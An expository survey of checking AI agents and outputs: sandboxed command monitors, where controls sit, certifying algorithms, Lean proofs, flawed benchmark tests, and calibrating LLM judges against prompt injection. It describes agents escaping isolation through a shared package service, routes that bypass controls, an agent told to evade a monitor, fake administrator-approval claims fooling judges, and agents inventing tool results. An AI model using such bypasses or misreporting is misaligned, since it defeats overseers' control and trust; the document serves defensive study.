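The refund assistant can take only a few kinds of action, each with a clear meaning, but an agent that writes software can run almost any command on a computer, and a command's effects are often unclear from its text. In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) present software of the same name that first runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. It records which files the command reads and writes, and holds back any network requests. It then translates the record into 11 kinds of basic action, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks these against a policy. If they comply, Tether makes the file changes permanent and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

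Tether can discard a command's effects, so it has more options than a gate that must decide before anything runs. Even so, Sistla and colleagues say it can enforce only safety properties.

Tether also labels files by how sensitive they are, and the labels follow the data when it is copied. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and then tries to upload the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether allows only the first, because the copy has made the report sensitive. A check that examines one command at a time cannot distinguish the two uploads. When Taneja and Weber tested their own product on three cases in which commands were dangerous only in combination, it detected none of them.

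Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of software agents, some harmless and some containing an attack. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope, but also 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 17 of those 74, the agent had used something like a search command, which opened secret files along with many others, and Tether had to treat the secret files as read. A monitor based on a language model, with the same policy in its instructions, blocked 89.2% of the attacks and 3.5% of the harmless runs.

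The 344 attacks within Tether's scope come only from runs in which it could trace and represent every action, which excludes runs with background processes or databases. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required someone to examine the content of the agent's work, such as harmful code in a file that the agent had permission to edit. Sistla and colleagues say that no formal monitor can handle such cases. Tether could intercept a further 36.3% and 71.5% of these other runs, respectively, under a stricter policy that bans background processes and databases altogether. That ban would seriously limit a company whose agents need a database to do their work.

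The researchers also refined their policy on recorded runs from the same benchmarks. If the 344 attacks had been a fresh random sample, blocking all of them would have shown, with 95% confidence, that the policy misses less than about 0.9% of attacks of that kind. Because the sample was used to refine the policy, that limit isn't justified, and we should expect somewhat worse results on new attacks.

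Sistla and colleagues used a proof-checking program to confirm that Tether's policy has seven properties, one of which is that secret data never reaches an outside computer. The proofs cover sequences of basic actions, but they do not show that Tether translates real commands into those actions correctly, and at first it sometimes did not. When the researchers told an AI agent to get past Tether, it succeeded in 40% of attempts against an early version. After repairs, the success rate fell to zero on the ten tasks they used.

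### Actions that never reach the check

Many companies place a check at one point between the agent and its tools, for example in a gateway that handles requests to other software. An agent may have other ways to act. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and work out which of them each of eight arrangements would check. One of the eight has no control at all. These are some of the others:

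| Where the control sits | Routes it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway for tools that the agent reaches over HTTP | 1 |
| Gateway for all separate tool programs, with direct internet access blocked | 3 |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Five of the routes bypass every arrangement except the one in the kernel, so combining several controls outside the kernel would not cover them. For instance, an agent can start a process that keeps running after the original command has ended, or hand a job to the computer's scheduler, though even a kernel control detects scheduled jobs only in some installations.

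A control in the kernel has a different weakness. It records that a program opened a certain file or contacted a certain address, but not which request from the agent led it to do so. A rule such as "refund only the customer who is asking" would be very hard to apply with only that information.

Toyoda and colleagues then tested the arrangements with real products, comparing each product's records with an independent record from the kernel. The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table comes from analysis rather than measurement. The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action they tried. But the kernel product they tested checked only seven of the 15 actions and missed all seven tool calls, because it monitors only certain kernel events. By "checked", they mean only that an action crossed a point where the control could evaluate it. The control may still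 have made the wrong decision.

Some proofs assume that nothing bypasses the control. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, prove their control layer safe on the assumption that every change to the system passes through it. Moon and Varshney's proof about agent software depends on a similar assumption. This is reasonable in a proof, but the company that installs the system then has to make sure the assumption is true.

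Companies with extensive expertise have failed to configure these restrictions correctly. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A proof that a monitor applies its policy correctly would not have helped if the configuration had given it the wrong boundary to enforce.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses another incident, at OpenAI, in more detail. During training and evaluation, OpenAI ran agents in separate isolated environments and blocked their direct connections to the internet. The agents could still use a shared service that supplied software packages and had internet access. They used this service to get around the restrictions and compromise systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mediation was incomplete because the restrictions did not cover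 this indirect connection.

The paper attributes the incident to an implementation that did not follow the principles and calls for better implementations. It rejects the conclusion that capable models will always escape their restrictions. That seems right as far as the principles go, but a company cannot tell from the principles whether its own installation follows them. It has to look for routes around the control, and it will test only the ones somebody has thought of.

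### Who writes the policy?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the AI model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an ordinary program, and should enforce security rules outside the model. Persistent attackers have repeatedly got past defences trained into models. People can read a written rule and compare it with what they intended. They can also tighten it safely, because permitting fewer actions cannot allow anything the old rules prohibited, provided the rules keep their meaning and the monitor works.

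The refund cap is also useful to a company that uses someone else's model. The cap does not depend on how the assistant behaves, so it still holds when the supplier suddenly replaces the model.

Somebody has to write the rules, and the position paper itself treats this as an unsolved problem. The meaning of an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on the situation, and formal policy languages cannot express it. People also keep giving agents new tasks, and the access an agent needs may become clear only halfway through a task. A language model could translate each instruction into formal rules, but the guarantee would cover the translation, which might differ from what the person meant.

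Even a simple rule can lose part of its meaning when it is formalized. The rule from the experiment by Kamath and colleagues allows refunds to "an existing gift card". The formal version in their paper tests only whether the name of the payment method contains "gift_card", not whether the card exists or belongs to the customer. The shop's software may well check that elsewhere, but Agent-C's perfect compliance score covers only the formal rule.

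It is also hard to know in advance which permissions an agent needs. Taneja and Weber had an agent follow the written instructions for 39 add-ons, called skills, and recorded the 144 commands it ran. About a third of the commands (34.7%) had a type of effect that none of the code examples in the instructions had. A company that set its permissions from those examples would have blocked many of these commands, whether or not the task needed them, but allowing everything would give it no protection. The right permissions also depend on the company, since a start-up may accept an installation step that a bank has to forbid.

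Writing a good policy can therefore take a long time. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for Linux, took about five years to develop. Their own policy has 24 rules, plus lists of sensitive files and approved addresses that they adjusted for each task.

The case for outside enforcement is therefore strongest for systems with a narrow job, such as the refund assistant. The shop can write exact rules about amounts, dates, cards and the number of refunds per order, and it has reliable records to check each refund against. It could also require a photo before the assistant refunds a broken vase, and a gate could enforce that rule perfectly. But the gate would still block some valid refunds and allow some invalid ones, because some customers with a broken vase will not send a photo and some photos will show a different vase.

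## When can inspecting an output establish that it is correct?

The shop has to examine the decisions themselves to catch invalid refunds that break none of its rules. The checkers it has tried so far make mistakes. For some kinds of output, though, a simple check can establish whether a single result is right, even if the program that produced it is very unreliable. A pupil who subtracts 17 from 52 and gets 35 can check the answer by adding 17 to 35 and seeing whether the sum is 52.

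### Checking an answer instead of a program

Blum and Kannan studied this kind of check in general in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (1995). Their program checker judges a program's output on one input. It must accept if the program is right on every input, and reject if the output on this input is wrong. In each case, the checker may err with a small probability that the user can choose.

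Neither condition covers a program that is right on this input but wrong on another, so the checker may accept or reject such a program. Acceptance is therefore strong evidence that this output is right, but rejection is evidence only that the program has a fault somewhere.

A checker often doesn't have the right answer, but it can get more information by running the program again. A project summary in the grants database Grantome describes checkers that run the program on several inputs related to the original one. For example, suppose a program compares two unlabelled diagrams of dots and lines and reports that they show different networks. The checker picks one of the diagrams at random, shuffles its dots, and runs the program again to test whether the result matches the first diagram.

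If the networks differ, a correct program always gives the answer that matches the coin toss. If they are the same, the shuffled diagram gives no information about the toss, so the program's answer matches half the time. A program that falsely reports "different" therefore has about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds. This assumes that the program has no access to the coin tosses and answers each question separately.

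### A certificate for a sorted list

An output is easier to check if the program supplies evidence for it. In *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2011) call an algorithm certifying if it produces such evidence, called a certificate, with each output. A certifying program has to be written to produce certificates, whereas Blum and Kannan were mainly concerned with programs in their standard form.

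Suppose the shop's software sorts four refund amounts, 40, 15, 40 and 8, and returns 8, 15, 40, 40. To be correct, the output must be in order and contain exactly the amounts in the input. Three comparisons between neighbours establish the order. *Certifying Algorithms* notes that checking the second requirement from the two lists alone is provably as hard as sorting. That check is still necessary, because 8, 15, 15, 40 is also in order, even though a second 15 has replaced one of the 40s.

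The certificate is a list of positions, here 4, 2, 1, 3. It claims that the first amount in the output came from position 4 of the input, the next from position 2, and so on. The checker goes through the output once and ticks off each position as it goes:

| Amount in the output | Claimed position in the input | Amount at that position | Already ticked off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 8 | No |
| 15 | 2 | 15 | No |
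| 40 | 1 | 40 | No |
| 40 | 3 | 40 | No |

Every amount matches, and the four entries use four different positions, so the output contains each input amount exactly once. The checker would reject the faulty output 8, 15, 15, 40 whatever certificate came with it, because both 15s would have to point to position 2, which would already be ticked off when the checker reached the second 15.

The checker's work grows in proportion to the length of the list. For a million amounts, it needs about two million steps, while a good general sorting method needs roughly 20 million comparisons. The checker is also much easier to trust than a fast sorting program. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* gives a 14-line checker with a formal proof of correctness. The same checker works for every sorting program that supplies such a certificate, because it depends only on what "sorted" means.

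A checker like this has a miss rate of zero, but it can block correct answers. If the program sorted the list correctly but supplied the positions 4, 2, 1, 1, the checker would reject the output because of the faulty certificate.

Mehlhorn also describes a way to do without the certificate, which is to prove one requirement for every run and check the other on each output. If a sorting program changes the list only by swapping entries, it is easy to prove that it never loses or adds one. It may be hard to prove that the program always puts the entries in order, but that can be checked by scanning the output.

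Even short checkers can contain mistakes. Alkassar and colleagues describe a checker for a matching problem in which a dating service wants to arrange as many simultaneous dates as possible. A published version did not test whether anyone had two dates. To verify a corrected checker formally, the researchers later had to prove that the program performs the intended tests, that passing those tests implies the matching is as large as possible, and that the data in memory represent the mathematical objects in the second proof.

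### Showing that no solution exists

It is usually easier to confirm a solution than to confirm that there isn't one. Suppose the shop needs a Saturday rota for Ann and Ben, with these rules:

- At least one of them works.
- If Ben works, so does Ann.
- If Ann works, so does Ben.

Anyone can check a planning program's proposal against each rule the plan must follow. Computer scientists call a proposal that meets every rule a satisfying assignment. It is a certificate that all the rules can be met together, regardless of how the program found it.

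If the manager adds a rule that Ann and Ben never work together, the program reports that no rota is possible, so there is no rota to check against the rules. With two people, the manager can try all four combinations, but with 300 people there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so the program has to supply a proof. In Ann and Ben's case, the first two rules require Ann to work, because if Ben works she must join him, and if he doesn't she is the only one left. The last two rules prevent her from working, because Ben would have to join her and they may not work together, so the rules contradict each other.

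Many programs that solve such problems write out proofs of this kind, and a simple checker can inspect each step. But the proofs may be very long. According to *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, a guarantee that they always stay reasonably short would settle a famous open question in computer science.

Some questions have short certificates for both answers. The software library LEDA included a program that decides whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. Alkassar and colleagues report that in 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's developers a network that the program had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a crossing-free drawing of it. The developers took some days to find the bug. They then changed the program to support a "no" by pointing out, inside the network, one of two small patterns that cannot be drawn without crossings. A user has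 to understand why those patterns are impossible to draw, but not the harder theorem that every undrawable network contains one.

The refund assistant's decisions have a similar asymmetry. If the assistant pays because the customer reported damage within two days, it can cite the message, and a checker can confirm the date. If it refuses because the customer never reported any damage, a checker has to search every channel the customer could have used.

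### What an accepted Lean proof establishes

Some AI outputs now come with very strong certificates. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten longstanding problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Quartz (2026) reported that all ten came with complete Lean proofs, with no uses of "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a proof.

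On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection, 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Some manuscripts had no Lean proof, and OpenAI warned that results without one could contain errors.

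OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected claims. These numbers don't give an error rate, because nobody had yet checked most of the collection.

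Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but some to contain errors that could be serious. He was concerned about the larger share without Lean proofs.

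When the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, this establishes that the formal statement follows from Lean's rules and definitions, but not that the statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, a proof checker would accept a proof that every refund both above 100 dollars and below 50 dollars was justified, because there are no such refunds. Definitions can also cause misreadings. For natural numbers in Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0, so a formula that looks familiar may state something unexpected.

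*Bolzano* (2026) describes a related risk in an AI system that extracts open problems from published sources and works on them. If the system extracts a problem inaccurately, a correct proof of the extracted version may not advance the original problem. Promising results are therefore compared with the source, including its assumptions and conventions.

Someone can also settle what a formal statement means before any AI system starts work on it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 open problems already stated in Lean, which AI systems must prove or disprove. The leaderboard on the Lean website works similarly, with a careful review of each new problem and automatic checks of the solutions. Each statement then has to be reviewed only once, however many proofs people submit.

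Many AI-generated results also come with a written paper, and the Lean proof may not follow the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, tested this with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean confirmed the theorem even though the proof they had submitted was wrong.

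Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One step in the paper limits the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker than the paper's claim. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

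A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof once experts have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. But Lean never checked the paper's stronger estimate, so a mathematician who wants to reuse that estimate can't rely on the Lean proof for it.

Some mathematicians object to relying on Lean without understanding the argument. Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. DeMillo and Lipton go further in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), arguing, as they did with Alan Perlis nearly fifty years ago, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and absorbing its proof. They add that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts use up the attention this requires.

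That is a good reason to want readable proofs, but a weaker reason to doubt the verified theorems, because human readers have trouble with long proofs too. The Indian Express article *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres and could not certify it as a whole. Hales then looked for a way to check it by computer.

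### Tests as partial specifications

Most software has no certificate and no formal proof, so programmers run it on examples for which they have decided what should happen. A set of tests is a partial specification because it covers only the chosen examples. It may also require details that nobody asked for.

Suppose the shop asks an AI system to write a program that accepts returns within 30 days and tells later customers that they are too late. The tests try a return on day 5 and another on day 45, and they expect the exact message "Return period over". Here are three possible programs:

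| Last day for returns | Message to late customers | Meets the request? | Passes the tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | "Return period over" | Yes | Yes |
| Day 40 | "Return period over" | No | Yes |
| Day 30 | "Too late to return this item" | Yes | No |

A test on day 31 would catch the program with the wrong deadline, but other faults could still go undetected. Removing the exact wording from the tests would let the last program pass, but the shop would then need another way to decide whether a message is acceptable. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. A failed test may not show the presence of a bug either, because the fault can be in the test, as it was with the last program.

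Faulty tests have affected some of the best-known measurements of AI programming. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that AI models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

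That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. We can't infer from the audit how common the fault is among the other 362 problems, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed, and unfair tests are one cause of failure. In July 2026 OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, another set of programming problems, and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken.

To find tests that accept wrong solutions, researchers have to examine the patches that passed. Wang, Pradel and Liu did this in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025). The benchmark used only part of each project's test suite, and about 8% of the patches it counted as correct failed the full suite. The researchers also generated new tests to compare patches with the human developers' solutions, and about 30% of the passing patches behaved differently. Patches that behave differently aren't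 necessarily wrong, but more than a quarter of those the researchers inspected definitely were.

The two kinds of mistake partly cancel out in a benchmark score, so a score can be nearly right even if many individual verdicts are wrong. Such a score doesn't help someone decide whether to install a particular patch.

### Guarantees about the physical world

When an untrusted program sorts a list or writes a Lean proof, a simple trusted program can check the result using only information inside the computer. The refund assistant's answers can't be checked this way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) proposes extending this kind of checking to AI systems that act in the physical world.

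The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces the proof, or the upper limit on probability, that Dalrymple and colleagues accept as a guarantee. Other people can check the proof without understanding how the AI system works inside.

For a robot arm in the shop's warehouse, the world model could include the arm's speed, its braking distance, the delay of its sensors and the speed at which people walk. The specification could be that the moving arm never touches anyone. If the verifier finds a proof, that proof covers every situation the model describes, which no number of trial runs could do. The proof does not cover a worker who slides across a wet floor towards the arm faster than anyone walks.

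The main objection is that nobody can write a good enough world model for the risks that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that their conclusions hold in the physical world only as far as the model and the data describe it accurately. An AI system could cause harm through biology, persuasion or markets, and predicting how a new molecule affects the human body is far harder than predicting how a robot arm brakes. A proof would also require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, which are often unavailable.

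Suppose a proof limits the chance of an accident to one in a million per year if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If they can't put a limit on the risk in that case, the overall limit is slightly above 1%, about 10,000 times the proven figure, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

A model can be cautious without being exact. The engineers could assume that a person may approach the arm at any speed up to a sprint. The proof would then cover the worker who slips, but the arm would stop more often and be less useful. This method works for quantities the engineers know are uncertain, but not for events they never considered, such as a worker reaching in with a long metal pole.

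The safety specification can also be wrong. "Never touches anyone" is reasonably clear, but people would disagree about any formal version of "does no serious harm to society". Bastounis and colleagues argue that even in mathematics, resolving every ambiguity in a text is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their claim is about the worst case, and experts agree on the meaning of most theorems, but a specification of harm would start from much vaguer language than mathematics does.

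The proposal therefore seems most promising for machines in controlled surroundings, where engineers already have tested models of what can happen. For a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, the world model would have to predict what those people do with the assistant's answers.

### Advice and forecasts

Some outputs can't be fully checked when people need to rely on them. Suppose the refund assistant tells a customer that her replacement vase has a 90% chance of arriving by Friday. On Monday, the shop can check that the parcel has left the warehouse and that the assistant read the courier's timetable correctly, but it can't yet compare the forecast with the outcome.

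Whether the vase arrives by Saturday won't show if the assistant's 90% forecast was right, because even if its forecasts are good, about one in ten parcels with that forecast should be late. The shop can test the forecasts as a group by collecting 1,000 forecasts of 90% and checking whether about 900 of the parcels arrived on time. But the assistant could also pass this test by giving every customer the same average figure, even in a week when a strike had stopped all deliveries to one city.

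Advice can remain uncertain for longer. Suppose a customer's vase has a small chip, and the assistant recommends returning it instead of keeping it with a 20-dollar discount. The better choice depends on how much the chip bothers her and whether she will find another vase she likes, and she will never see how the other option would have turned out. A checker can confirm that the discount is available, that the return period is still open and that the assistant quoted the policy accurately, but she may still wish she had kept the vase.

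## What does inspection guarantee when the checker can be wrong?

Most AI outputs have no checker as reliable as those for sorted lists and Lean proofs, so companies use a classifier (a model trained to separate acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones), a second language model told to judge the first one's work, or a human reviewer. All of these make mistakes, so the most the shop can guarantee is a rate, such as "the checker misses at most 5% of wrong decisions". It needs evidence for that rate and a reason to think the rate will hold for future requests.

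### Choosing a threshold

Many checkers don't begin with a yes or a no. A classifier computes a score, and a developer can ask a language model to rate an output from 0 to 100. Somebody then chooses the score at which the software starts to block. Suppose the shop's checker gives each of the day's 10,000 decisions a suspicion score in one of four bands:

| Score | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Right decisions blocked per wrong one caught |
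|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 240 | 96 | 0.4 |
| High | 120 | 384 | 3.2 |
| Medium | 30 | 1,920 | 64 |
| Low | 10 | 7,200 | 720 |

If the shop blocks the top two bands, it gets the checker from the earlier example, which misses 10% of wrong decisions and blocks 5% of right ones. Other thresholds give other results:

| The shop blocks | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
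| Very high scores | 40% | 1% |
| High scores and above | 10% | 5% |
| Medium scores and above | 2.5% | 25% |
| Everything | 0% | 100% |

These pairs form a trade-off curve when plotted. Changing the threshold moves the shop along the curve but doesn't make the checker any better at telling right decisions from wrong ones.

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the way to get the fewest false alarms for a given miss rate is to block first where there are the fewest right decisions for each wrong one. Suppose the shop wants to miss only 5% of the 400 wrong decisions, so it has to catch 380. Blocking the top two bands catches 360. Blocking a random two-thirds of the medium band catches 20 more on average. In total the shop blocks 1,760 of the right decisions, or 18.3%.

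No other rule based on these scores can do better. If the shop released enough of the high band to let 10 wrong decisions through, it would also release 32 right ones. But it would then have to catch another 10 wrong decisions in the medium band, and to do that it would have to hold back 640 right ones.

Ray applies this result to the checks that companies put around AI agents. When the available information is fixed, no rule, combination of rules or wrapper (extra software around a checker) can beat the best achievable curve.

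But a real checker may be far from that curve. A language model that reads a customer's message may overlook something in it, so a better prompt or a second model can help even if neither adds new information. Ray measured the probability that a judge scores a random violation higher than a random harmless item. It was 0.814 for the best of three judges, and averaging the three judges' scores raised it to 0.839. Ray did not test whether a difference this small could be due to chance.

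New information can improve the best achievable curve. A photo of the broken vase might reveal what no analysis of the order record could. But the checker has to be able to use the information. Ray built 123 pairs of cases in which an agent proposes the same action and only the source of the instruction differs: the user in one case, and untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A judge that sees only the action can do no better than chance, or 50%. When judges also saw the source, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the unauthorised case the higher score 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters scored 56.1%, and one with half a billion stayed at 50%.

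The curve also depends on what the checker has to catch. Ray tested Llama Guard 3, Meta's classifier for harmful content. On a small hand-made set of agent actions, it caught 85% of violations and blocked 9% of harmless actions. On instructions from a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, it caught only 54% and blocked 10%. A company that had measured the classifier only on the hand-made set would have expected it to miss 15% of violations, but it missed 46% on the benchmark.

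### Setting the threshold from labelled mistakes

A real shop does not have the counts in these tables, but its staff could carefully review old decisions until they had found, say, 99 wrong ones. The shop could then use those 99 decisions to set a threshold that limits the miss rate, with a method called conformal calibration.

The shop runs its checker on the 99 wrong decisions and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. For a target of 5%, it sets the threshold at the fifth-lowest score and blocks every new decision that scores at least as high. A new wrong decision gets through only if it scores below the threshold. If it is the same kind of mistake as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. Only five of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 5%.

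With n labelled mistakes and a target of δ, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)δ, rounded down to a whole number. If the position rounds down to zero, the method has too little data and blocks everything. A 5% target needs at least 19 labelled mistakes, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the checker works, so even a useless checker can meet the target by blocking more decisions. The method doesn't limit the false-block rate, so an organization that reports only that its checker "meets a 5% miss target" might be blocking every decision.

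The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 mistakes that the staff could have found. The shop has only one such set, so its real miss rate may be higher than 5%. If the mistakes are a random sample and no scores are tied, there is about a 9% chance that the shop's threshold misses more than 8% of wrong decisions.

An agent that takes many steps needs a stricter threshold, because each step is another chance to miss a violation. If an agent takes 20 steps and the company wants at most a 10% chance of a missed violation per task, it can simply divide the target by 20. This sets a limit of 0.5% for each step, and calibration then needs at least 199 labelled violations. Ray shows that a company can avoid the division by calibrating on whole tasks instead of single steps, but it then needs past tasks that resemble the future ones.

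All of this assumes that future mistakes resemble the labelled ones. If fraudsters invent a new story about lost parcels, the 99 old mistakes give no limit on how often the checker misses the new ones. Attackers can also change the text the checker reads. Ray added a short claim of prior approval by an administrator to each of 35 violations and kept the threshold at 50 out of 100. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. For one judge, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, it rose from 23% to 80%. The results for the other three judges were inconclusive, and two of them, both Claude models, missed slightly fewer violations with the added claim.

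In principle, a company can allow for attacks by calibrating to a lower target. If it knows that no attack can add more than 2 percentage points to the miss rate, it can aim for 3% to keep the rate from exceeding 5%. But testing one phrase shows only how much that phrase raises the miss rate, and other attacks could raise it more, so the company would need some other way to establish the upper limit.

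### How much a low miss rate costs

Ray tested calibration on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user requests and 35 were instructions that an attacker might hide in an email or a web page. All 23 judges scored every instruction. Ray then split the instructions in half in 500 different ways, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the results on the other.

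With a 5% target, every judge blocked everything because the sample was too small, so the result does not show that the judges were bad. A 5% target needs at least 19 violations, and half of the 35 is only 17 or 18.

With a 10% target, Gemma 2 missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of ordinary requests. The sample was also too small here. With 17 or 18 violations, the rule sets the threshold at the lowest score among them, so a single violation that looks harmless can make the judge block most requests. With a 20% target, the judge missed 13.8% of violations, but the true figure could have been as high as 26.4%.

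The judges saw only the text of each instruction, not the conversation or the agent's earlier actions, so the results may not carry over to judges with more context. On an easier test, Ray's hand-made set of 60 agent actions, a judge with 7 billion parameters and a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked a much smaller share of the harmless actions, only 3%. The shop therefore can't tell what share of harmless requests it will block at a given miss rate until it has tried its own checker on its own requests.

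### Blocking changes what happens next

These tests score a fixed list of items, but an agent can react when software blocks one of its actions. Suppose a checker blocks a wrongful refund. One assistant might end the conversation, while another might offer the customer store credit for the same amount, which gives the checker another chance to make a mistake. If the shop records conversations with the checker switched off, both assistants may behave identically and get the same scores.

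Ray proves that in cases like this, no method can work out how much must be given up to reach a given level of safety from scores and unblocked runs alone. The shop has to switch the checker on and observe what the assistant does.

Ray did this with a small AI agent that carried out AgentDojo tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and messaging software. Some of the text that the agent read contained hidden instructions from an attacker, a technique called prompt injection. A judge scored each action before it ran, and the software dropped actions that reached the threshold. Ray ran 949 episodes without a judge and repeated them with each of two judges:

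| | No judge | 3-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions blocked | 0% | 78% | 12% |
| Successful attacks | 45 | 4 | 30 |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 18.0% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most of the attacks, but it blocked more than three-quarters of what the agent tried to do. In the simulated office software, no attack succeeded even without a judge, yet the smaller judge blocked 85% of actions and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The larger judge did little to hinder the agent, but it may not have helped either. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 30, but the drop was not statistically significant when Ray allowed for differences between the four environments.

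In another run of 389 matched episodes, the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 attacks succeeded only when it was on. The larger judge prevented 29, but 22 succeeded only when it was on. Ray explains that when the software blocks an action, the agent takes a different path, which can lead it into another attack. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because repeated runs did not always give the same results.

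The scores from the fixed list did not predict the live results well. Gemma 2, the reference judge in the earlier test, did not significantly reduce attacks in the banking and messaging tasks at any of the three thresholds Ray tried. The results come from one small agent that failed most of its tasks even without a judge, so a company with a stronger agent should expect different numbers and would still need to run its own agent with the checker on.

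### Comparison with random blocking

A checker that blocks many outputs will stop some wrong ones even if it chooses them at random. Chance explains little of the shop's result, because its checker catches 360 wrong decisions and would catch only about 34 if it blocked the same total number of decisions at random.

In other cases, the comparison changes how a result looks. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the agent's tool calls have failed twice or when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave wrong answers to 55.8% of 600 tasks without the monitor and 32.8% with it, which looks like a large improvement.

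But the monitor withheld answers to 33.5% of the tasks. Withholding the same share at random would have cut wrong answers from 55.8% to 37.1% of all tasks. So about 19 points of the 23-point reduction came from answering fewer questions, and only about 4 from picking out wrong answers.

Even those 4 points depend on how Gurram counted wrong answers. The first count was crude and looked for matching words in a reference text. Gurram then wrote a stricter program that compared each answer with what the tools had returned. On the tasks this program could check, the monitor withheld 186 answers. Without the monitor, the agent had got 100 of those tasks wrong, while a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of the verdicts, which may explain part of the shortfall, but there is no sign that the monitor chose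 better than chance.

The rule about numbers seems to have done more harm than good. By the crude count, only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 56% of all answers. One reason was that it treated list numbers and parts of dates as numbers the agent had made up.

Ray's experiment did not include random blocking of 78% of actions as a comparison. If each attack had needed only one action and the agent had not retried, about 10 of the 45 attacks would still have succeeded under random blocking at that rate. The smaller judge let 4 succeed, so it probably did better than chance, but much of the reduction may have come from how many actions it blocked.

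### Human reviewers

Companies often measure other checkers against human judgement. But human reviewers can miss many errors, as did the experts who caught only 44% of those planted in assessments of teaching videos. Reviewers can also agree with one another and all be wrong.

In Gurram's study, three people labelled 100 agent runs as right or wrong and were unanimous on 91. Gurram's stricter program could check 85 of the runs, and its verdict differed from the human majority's on 18. The tool records supported the program's verdict in 16 of those cases and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool and had described a plausible result instead.

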